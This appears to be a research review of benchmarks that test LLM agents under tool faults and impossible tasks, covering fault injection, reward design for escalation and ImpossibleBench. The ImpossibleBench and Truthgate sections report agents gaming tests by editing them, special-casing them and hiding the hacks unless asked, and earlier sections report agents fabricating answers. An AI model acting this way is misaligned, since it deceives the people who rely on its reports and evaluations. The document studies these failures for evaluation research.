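Gemini's entire gain on loud permanent faults came from stopping when it had no path left, so its overall improvement of 12.5 points is no evidence that the warning helped it find another path. The gains on silent faults are more convincing because all three models also improved on tasks with alternative paths.

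The 48% may include runs that stopped without completing the task, because one of the paper's examples of success on a C2 task with a silent permanent fault is a run in which the agent halts.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides better evidence, from tests of four models on 80 of the C3 and C4 tasks with silent faults. All the agents already had the warning. In half the runs, when a tool's result broke a pattern seen in fault-free runs, such as a price always being positive, a monitor also attached a notice listing tools that could redo the step. The monitor raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate control, a notice without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. The alternatives evidently existed, but many agents had failed to use them.

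Repeating every tool call is enough to handle transient silent faults. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent each call twice and gave the agent only the second response. Seven open models then averaged 60.4% on ToolMaze tasks with these faults, compared with 54.2% on tasks without any fault. But the policy also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, so it would be unsuitable for the refund agent, which must never pay twice.

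### RetryRealistic and the locked file

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a separate study despite the similar title, also provides a way around each fault. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, gives agents eight tools that work with real files, real databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a checkable answer and a designed recovery path. The shortest solution to each task takes two to seven calls, and the agent is allowed 20 steps.

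Three of the nine fault types (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six are permanent. Four models attempted every suitable pairing of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Of these, 45.6% ended with a correct answer, 17.3% with a fabricated one and 37.1% with an honest failure, in which the agent reported the problem or gave no result. The two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were correct in 67.6% and 62.9% of their runs.

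Adding an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7% but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged at 44.9%. This is not evidence for or against solvability, because the instruction encouraged honesty without suggesting another route.

A more active intervention did raise the share of correct answers, to 56.3%. A stronger model watched for errors and advised the agent, and a program compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. The agent had the same tools and faced the same faults, so by the same argument as for ToolMaze's warning, at least a tenth of the episodes were solvable ones that the agents had been failing.

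The results differed greatly between faults:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Partial data with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In the last row, only about 19 of 288 runs with a denied permission succeeded, which looks suspiciously low for a test in which every task has a recovery path. Either the agents overlooked the path, they couldn't complete it in 20 steps, or it wasn't really open to them.

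RetryRealistic normally prevents agents from changing a file's permissions. In a follow-up test on the same 24 tasks, removing that restriction raised DeepSeek's correct answers from 9.7% to 81.9%. DeepSeek could therefore do the rest of the work within the limit once it could open the file. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so it also lacked the skill to make or use the repair.

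However, unlocking the file is a different path from the designed one. The follow-up rules out the step limit and a general lack of skill as explanations for DeepSeek's failures, but it doesn't show that the designed path worked. The paper calls permission denials "nearly unrecoverable", which is hard to reconcile with every task having a usable path.

A likely explanation is that the faults act at different levels. RetryRealistic creates a "not found" error by intercepting a call to a particular tool, so the agent may be able to read the same file with a different tool. A denied permission comes from the operating system and applies to the file itself, so every tool that reads the file fails and the agent needs another source for the data. The refund agent would have the same problem if L and S both queried one customer database. An outage of L would leave S working, but an outage of the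 database would disable both, even though they look like independent routes in a list of tools. A tester therefore has to check what the alternatives depend on, as well as count them.

RetryRealistic forbade the agent to unlock the file in the main experiment, so this repair doesn't make those episodes solvable. In a real company, an agent that gave itself access to a locked payment file could do more harm than one that failed to pay a refund. Many of the 78.1% of runs that ended in honest failure may therefore have ended the way the company would want.

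The tester can settle this by listing the repairs the agent may make, then running a script that follows the designed path with the fault switched on. RetryRealistic has 175 task-fault pairs, so this would take 175 scripted runs, compared with the 2,100 agent runs.

Another experiment does help to distinguish failures where no alternative route existed from failures where the agent missed one. It kept the target and duration of the fault the same on 27 tasks and changed only what the tool returned. Agents answered correctly 60.5% of the time when the tool returned an explicit denial, but only 42.0% of the time when it returned a plausible part of the data. The other sources of data were the same in both cases, so the difference comes mostly from agents failing to notice the fault. In one example, an agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half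 the rows. The agent could have avoided that mistake only if something available to it revealed the missing rows. ToolMaze requires its silent faults to be recognizable, which makes them fairer in this respect.

### How often would the agent have failed anyway?

Even a scripted run along a working path can't show that the fault caused an agent's failure. On ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 23% of the tasks with no fault. With the warning, its success rate under loud transient faults was within two percentage points of its fault-free rate, so those faults did almost no harm. A tester who looked only at the faulted runs would see a failure rate of about 25% and attribute it to the faults.

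Some failures may come from the test program. Dip and colleagues found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept all of them in the conversation. The model then continued as if the other calls had run. Dip and colleagues fixed this for their own experiments and repeated the affected runs.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured the fault-free baseline most carefully. Six models attempted 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, with at most 15 tool calls per run. Each fault fired once and later calls worked normally, so the fault did not block recovery. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. This comparison avoids blaming the fault for a mistake that the model makes every time.

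But when the study compared two fault-free runs in this way, they ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

| Fault | Same final state as a fault-free run | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3% | |
| wrong value, no error | 60.4% | −2.9 points |
| timeout | 59.6% | −3.7 points |
| renamed parameter | 59.2% | −4.1 points |
| missing tool | 39.9% | −23.4 points |

An injector that did nothing would therefore appear to cause failure 36.7% of the time. A timeout appears to cause failure 40.4% of the time, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. Only the missing tool clearly increased failures.

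The wrong values were more harmful than the table suggests, because the table compares only the state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user hasn't changed the environment, so it can still count as recovered.

This variation is especially a problem for adversarial fault search because the adversary keeps any fault that seems to work. Suppose it tries ten harmless faults on a task, once each, and every run has a 63.3% chance of matching the reference. There is a 99% chance that at least one fault will look like a successful attack. Repeating the apparent successes with and without the fault would expose most of these false positives.

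Smaller effects take more repeats to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 70 runs with the fault and 70 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop the size of the one caused by the missing tool. For a drop the size of the one caused by timeouts, the tester would need about 2,700 of each. The baseline also has to come from the model under test, because agreement between fault-free runs ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% across models.

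The study describes the missing-tool fault inconsistently. According to its method, the tool works again after the first failed call, but the discussion calls this the one fault that no retry can undo. If the tool does return, every episode can still be solved, but the agent has just been told the tool is unavailable and has little reason to call it again. If it doesn't return, some episodes may be unwinnable, because the injector picks a tool from the known solution without checking for a substitute. Replaying the known solution with one extra call to the missing tool would show which description is right.

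### Faults that never fire

A planned fault does nothing if the agent never makes the call that would trigger it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 226 of 1,536 planned faults (15%) never fired. Timeouts fired in 99% of the runs where they were planned and wrong values in 97%, because both could affect any tool. Missing-tool faults fired in only 71% and renamed parameters in 74%, because they could fire only when the agent called a particular tool.

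The study left those runs out of its analysis. This is reasonable, but it can distort the comparison with the baseline, which covers all the tasks. If agents call the targeted tool more often on difficult tasks, part of the 23-point drop for missing tools comes from task difficulty. Comparing faulted and fault-free runs on the same mix of tasks would reduce this distortion.

RetryRealistic's results include runs in which the fault had no effect. The fault never fired in 118 of the 2,100 "faulted" runs, and in another 84 the partial-data fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row. Together, these make up about 10% of the runs. Depending on how they ended, the share of correct answers among the rest could be anywhere from 40% to 50%.

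The partial-data fault is affected more. It left the data unchanged in 101 of 324 runs, so the reported fabrication rate of 38.3% is probably too low. If all the fabrications happened in the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was 56%.

ToolMaze reduces the problem by letting the fault follow the agent's choice within a group, but an agent may still never reach that step. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weaker models, had a recovery rate of 69.49% on C2 tasks with loud transient faults and the ordinary prompt. With 100 runs, the only fraction that rounds to this figure is 41 recoveries out of 59, so the fault fired in only 59 runs. A weak agent can therefore avoid many faults by going wrong before it reaches them. Testers should report the success rate both over all planned runs and over the runs in which the fault fired, and an adversary should get no credit for a failure that happened before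 its fault did.

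## Bench2Robust and ImpossibleBench: episodes with no path left

ToolMaze and RetryRealistic leave a working path in most of their episodes. Bench2Robust deliberately closes every path in some training episodes, so that the agent encounters situations where it should stop. ImpossibleBench also closes every path deliberately, but its purpose is to catch agents that cheat.

### Three kinds of episode

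When a tester injects faults purely at random, luck decides which response was right. An agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that retries for good reasons looks foolish if it doesn't. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, therefore fix the right response before the episode starts:

- In a retry episode, no tool is permanently blocked, so the original path works if the agent keeps trying.
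- In a switch episode, the program blocks one of several interchangeable tools for the whole episode, and the agent may have to use another.
- In an impossible episode, the program blocks every path to the goal, and the agent should escalate.

Each time the agent calls a tool, the program does the following:

1. If the tool is blocked, it returns a failure message and doesn't run the call.
2. If the episode has already had five random faults, or the last two calls to this tool both failed, it runs the call normally.
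3. Otherwise it draws at random. The call runs normally 60% of the time. In 26% of cases the agent gets an error message and the call doesn't run. In the other 14% the call runs, but the program silently alters the response, for example by changing a number by 10% to 25%.

Permanent blocks don't count towards the budget of five. This keeps an unlucky series of random faults from turning a retry episode into an impossible one.

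A switch episode doesn't always require the agent to switch tools, because the program picks the blocked tool at random instead of basing the choice on which tool the agent calls first, as ToolMaze does.

The program also makes retrying a payment after an error message safer than it is in reality. The agent can always retry without paying twice, because the first call never ran. A real payment service may move the money and then time out, a case that Chen and colleagues acknowledge they don't simulate. Silent faults are more dangerous, because if payment tool R pays the refund but the altered response gives its status as "pending", an agent that retries pays the customer twice.

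### How many calls the faults can cost

An agent that retries after every error message loses one call to each random fault, so a ten-call task takes at most 15 calls. In a switch episode, it may also waste two calls on the blocked tool before it gives up on it. Training episodes have a limit of 25 steps. If every step is a tool call and the substitute needs no extra calls, the worst cases are:

| Calls needed without faults | Most calls, retry episode | Most calls, switch episode |
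|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 17 |
| 18 | 23 | 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 27 |

Tasks of up to 18 calls therefore stay winnable in both kinds of episode, but a 20-call task can become unwinnable when a switch is necessary. The refund task needs only two calls, so the limit on consecutive faults protects it more than the budget does. At worst, the lookup tool L and then R each fail twice before working, which uses six calls and four of the five faults.

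This arithmetic covers only faults that the agent notices. Five calls to five different tools have a 53% chance of including at least one silent fault. An agent can still read a record reliably by calling L 11 times, because the budget allows at most five wrong results and the true record always has a majority. But four identical calls reduce the training reward to zero, which makes this strategy pointless.

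Three identical calls halve the reward, which penalizes some good behaviour. After two failures in a row, a third call to an unblocked tool is certain to work, but an agent that makes it loses half its reward. About 7% of calls would run into two errors in a row. The limit could also teach the agent that a third consecutive failure proves a tool is blocked, which is true in this program but not always in real services.

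### What faults and training did to the scores

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Faults lowered the pass rate in 69 of the 70 comparisons. The exception was a rise of 6 points on a set of only 50 tasks, which is within the noise. The largest drop was 46.7 points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. A model could score well without faults and still drop sharply with them, as MiniMax-M2.5 did on telecom tasks, falling from 91.2% to 71.1%. The 40% fault rate is a deliberate stress test, so these drops don't predict performance in live use.

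Qwen3-4B often gave up too soon. When tools failed, its average episode shortened from 11.9 steps to 10.3. In one example, its first attempt to find a customer returned garbled output, and it immediately transferred the customer to a human. It could have searched by email address instead, just as the refund agent can use S.

They then trained this model on 937 retail tasks and tested it on another 402. During training, the prompt included a block of recovery advice they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists substitutes for each tool and gives rules, such as retrying at least once and escalating only after trying the alternatives. It also includes estimates, based on earlier runs, of how often an episode still succeeded after each type of error.

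| Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, advice removed for the test | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with advice | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, advice alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3. By the same argument as for ToolMaze's warning, many of the failed episodes must have been solvable. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the list of substitutes and the rules raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. The version in the table also updates its estimates after every test episode based on whether the agent succeeded. A deployed agent would rarely get such prompt and reliable feedback. The gain from training was measured in only one run, so nobody knows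 how much it would vary between runs.

Plain reinforcement learning without the advice did not improve the pass rate, which was 23.0% compared with 23.2% for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues say this is because an untrained model recovers too rarely to provide examples worth reinforcing. This is plausible, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Their full system scored 45.9% on the same tasks, but it had the advice during both training and testing.

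They also varied the fault budget:

| Budget and most faults in a row on one tool | Untrained | Trained, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 and 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

The budget hardly affects the untrained model, probably because one or two faults usually make it fail. It has a much larger effect on an agent that can recover, since that agent is still working on the task when the later faults arrive. Raising the budget from five faults to seven makes little difference to either, because 12 calls with a 40% fault rate would average only 4.8 faults even without a budget. The fault rate had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues cut it to 5%, the untrained model passed 53.2% of the tasks and the trained one 62.2%.

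### When all eight attempts fail

Unwinnable episodes cause a particular problem in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely. With eight attempts that score 1 for success and 0 for failure, this gives:

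| Successes | Group average | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the strength of the resulting update equals that standard deviation, which for *k* successes out of eight is √(*k*(8 − *k*))/8, the square root of the learnability score p(1−p). In an unwinnable episode *k* is 0, so the eight full runs produce no learning signal.

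Groups like this are common even when every task is solvable. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups gave no signal when a model trained on school mathematics with four attempts per question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, recommends logging the share of such groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements look normal.

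The usual remedy is to drop groups whose runs all get the same result and draw new tasks, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes. This keeps those groups out of the update, but the compute spent on their runs is still wasted, and hard tasks are discarded along with impossible ones. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) makes hard tasks usable by starting the model partway through a known solution, but this can't help with impossible episodes because they have no solution.

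*Gradient Starvation* proposes a simpler fix that gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the group's other results. That works for mathematics, where every question has an answer. In an unwinnable tool episode, it would discourage everything the agent did in all eight attempts, including an honest decision to escalate.

### What partial credit rewards

Bench2Robust avoids many of the empty groups by giving partial credit. A completed task scores 1, minus 0.02 for each step beyond 12. A failed task scores 0.3 times the share of required actions the agent carried out. Without this, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in their scores.

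But partial credit also gives unwinnable episodes a signal, which can favor the wrong behavior. Suppose R is down for the whole episode, and the refund requires two actions, finding the order and paying. An attempt that finds the order gets 0.3 × ½ = 0.15.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Score | Advantage | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the order, then invented a refund | 3 | 0.15 | +0.04 | +0.58 |
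| Found the order, then escalated | 3 | 0.15 | +0.04 | +0.58 |
| Escalated at the first error | 2 | 0 | −0.11 | −1.73 |

Inventing a refund is reinforced as strongly as escalating honestly. The last column is also the same as for a group with six real successes and two failures, because the division removes the difference between the consolation score of 0.15 and the score of 1 for a completed refund.

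*CoRPO* (2025) notes that group averages can reinforce a failed attempt just because it was less bad than the others. For example, when *OpenReward* (2025) credited a model for using the right tools even if its final judgment was wrong, the model started making far too many tool calls.

Bench2Robust's grouping of attempts may create another problem. Each group has 16 attempts at one task, eight without faults and eight with them, and the training settings specify "unified normalization". If this means that all 16 share one average, impossible episodes are compared with ordinary runs of the same task. Suppose the eight fault-free attempts succeed and score 1, while the eight with faults are impossible and score 0. The average is then 0.5 and every impossible attempt gets an advantage of −0.5, so training would discourage correct escalation as strongly as fabrication.

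### Should escalation earn a reward?

Chen and colleagues chose not to reward escalation. The benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping, and they feared a reward would teach the agent to stop too early. The agent's only positive encouragement to stop is the advice in its prompt.

They acknowledge that they therefore can't show that the agent learned when to stop. Its escalation rate rose during training, from 23.7% before the first impossible episodes to 33.3% afterwards. But the share of impossible episodes rose from zero to as much as 25% over the same period, so the agent may have escalated more only because it faced more of them. The final tests contain only solvable episodes.

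Models that haven't been trained to recognize when to stop do it poorly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, cites an earlier test in which leading models scored 37% to 45% on recognizing unsolvable tool tasks.

The fear of early stopping is also reasonable, and the last phase of the training shows why. A quarter of its episodes are impossible. Suppose correct escalation earns *e*, wrong escalation earns nothing, and the agent completes 20% of the solvable episodes. An agent that always tries and never escalates averages 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, while one that escalates immediately every time averages 0.25*e*. If *e* is above 0.6, giving up at once pays better. An agent that completes 40% of the solvable episodes averages 0.3 by trying, and then no value of *e* up to 1 makes giving up worthwhile. (These figures leave out partial credit.)

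However, the agent can also try first and escalate when nothing works, which in this example would earn 0.15 + 0.25*e*, more than either trying or escalating alone. A weak agent may settle on giving up before it learns to do this. The strategy also fails when the fault is silent, because an agent that doesn't know it has failed won't escalate.

Rewarding only correct escalation is very important. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and every escalation earns 0.3. If eight attempts at a solvable task consist of one success, four early escalations and three failures, the average reward is 0.275. Escalating earns more than that, so training encourages it. If one of the failures had been a success, the average would be 0.4 and training would discourage escalating. A reward for every escalation is therefore most harmful on hard tasks, where the agent most needs practice. Bench2Robust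 could avoid this, since its program can identify which episodes are impossible.

Several studies have rewarded stopping, though none for tool outages. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for abandoning a line of reasoning and uses the size of the reward to control how often the model stops. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives a reward of +1 for declining a question that lacks necessary information. The model must first state whether the question is answerable, and part of the reward depends on whether its response is consistent with that statement.

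*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) tested whether a trained model declined the right tasks by forcing it to answer those it would otherwise have declined. On a mixed set of tasks, 86% of these forced answers were wrong, compared with 58% when the model had to answer everything. On a set of coding problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. The model had clearly learned to decline selectively, although it would have solved about one in seven of the tasks it declined on the mixed set.

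*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the refund agent's situation. Each of its 300 coding and database tasks has three to five pieces of information removed, blurred or contradicted. An agent can recover this information only by asking a simulated human. When the reference models could not ask, they passed at most 5% of the time, so each task is practically impossible until the agent asks.

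The agents were bad at asking for the information they needed. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the coding tasks, its pass rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves):

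Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks scores zero. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a reward based on this measure asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and databases.

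This is good evidence that a reward can teach an agent to ask without teaching it to ask constantly. It's weaker evidence about stopping for good, because here the human's answer lets the agent finish the task. It applies best to the case where the refund agent finds conflicting records, since a person could settle which amount is right. If R is down, a person's answer won't restore it, so the agent gets no later success to confirm that it was right to escalate.

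### ImpossibleBench: a pass means cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

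For example, if a function should return 4 for an input of 2, the one-off version of the tests requires 5, and the conflicting version requires both 4 and 5. The agent's instructions give the specification priority over the tests and tell it to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. The agent can't follow the specification and also pass the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

Each version of the collection has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter programming puzzles. A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any changes that let the official solution or the unchanged code pass, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no official solutions for LiveCodeBench and did no such check there. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, about three out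 of 103, so a few faulty tasks could explain that result.

On SWE-bench the cheating rates were far too high for this to matter. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's rate was 54%.

The agents cheated in several ways. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite an instruction not to. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and cheated in the code itself. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text, so its code passed two contradictory tests. Other agents wrote code that counted how often a test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call.

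Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of these tasks. When told to stop if a test was flawed, and not to change the code to fit it, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting the agent request human intervention, which ended the run immediately, worked better there. Zhong and colleagues found that this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, so the agents sometimes stopped when they could have succeeded. For some models, then, a clear way to escalate can prevent much of the cheating without any training or reward.

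### Newer models and hackable rewards

Newer models still cheat on these tasks, but at different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench versions. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet cheated only on the one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%.

Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced Sonnet's cheating on the same 60 tasks. The number of cases fell from 22 to 8 when the model was told there was an AI reviewer, to 6 when it was told the session was recorded, and to 1 when it was told not to write special cases for the tests. Its success on the original tasks didn't measurably change.

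In 16 of 55 cases, the model wrote the special case before running any test, so the cheating was not always a last resort after repeated failures. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case all 55 times, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted. An operator who relied on the agent to volunteer it would have missed every Sonnet and Opus case.

Anthropic uses a similar test for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes tasks such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The agent should report the problem rather than write the email itself and forward that. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card, the model took such shortcuts in 13.3% of these tasks with neutral instructions and 3.8% with instructions that discouraged them.

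Impossible tasks can also reveal that training has taught a model to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench rose from 3% to 38%. Earlier training to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, did not prevent the model from learning to cheat.

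Impossible episodes are risky to train on because the only way to pass them is to cheat. If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and one fools the checker, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125, so training reinforces the cheating. This would happen with the refund agent if the scoring program accepted the agent's own statement that it had paid. A group in which all eight attempts fail is harmless by comparison, because every advantage is zero.

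### What only an impossible task can measure

When a task is solvable, an agent can pass honestly or by cheating, so each pass has to be judged. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in solvable machine-learning tasks and uses language models as judges. The judges classified between 20.8% and 76.1% of submissions as cheating, depending on the agent. The accuracy of these figures depends on the definition of cheating the judges applied. In ImpossibleBench, a pass is enough to show cheating, provided the task really is impossible.

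This also makes impossible tasks useful for checking the judges. Zhong and colleagues gave known cheating runs to language models acting as monitors. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where some agents defended their changes with plausible arguments about backward compatibility.

An impossible task also tests whether an agent will stop when it can't succeed, which solvable episodes never test. It exposes agents that always find some way to report success. *Why Do Models Task Game*, a study on the Alignment Forum, found that models that cheat more in agent tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist.

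But a low cheating rate doesn't prove that the agent stopped well. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheats, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that reports the contradiction. None of the models in Ghosh's tests passed a conflicting task. This may reflect the difficulty of cheating more than honesty, because a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests.

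Impossible tasks also don't show how an agent behaves when success is difficult but possible. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of harder ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code before it can cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the opposite in solvable games with planted loopholes, where most models cheated more as the games got harder.

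An agent that escalates every time would also get a perfect score on impossible tasks. Testing it on the original versions as well would expose this, because it would fail all of them. For the refund agent, the most informative pair would be one episode in which R is down for good and another in which R returns the same error twice and then recovers. The agent can't tell them apart at first, so it can do well on both only if it retries long enough to see whether R recovers and stops if it doesn't.
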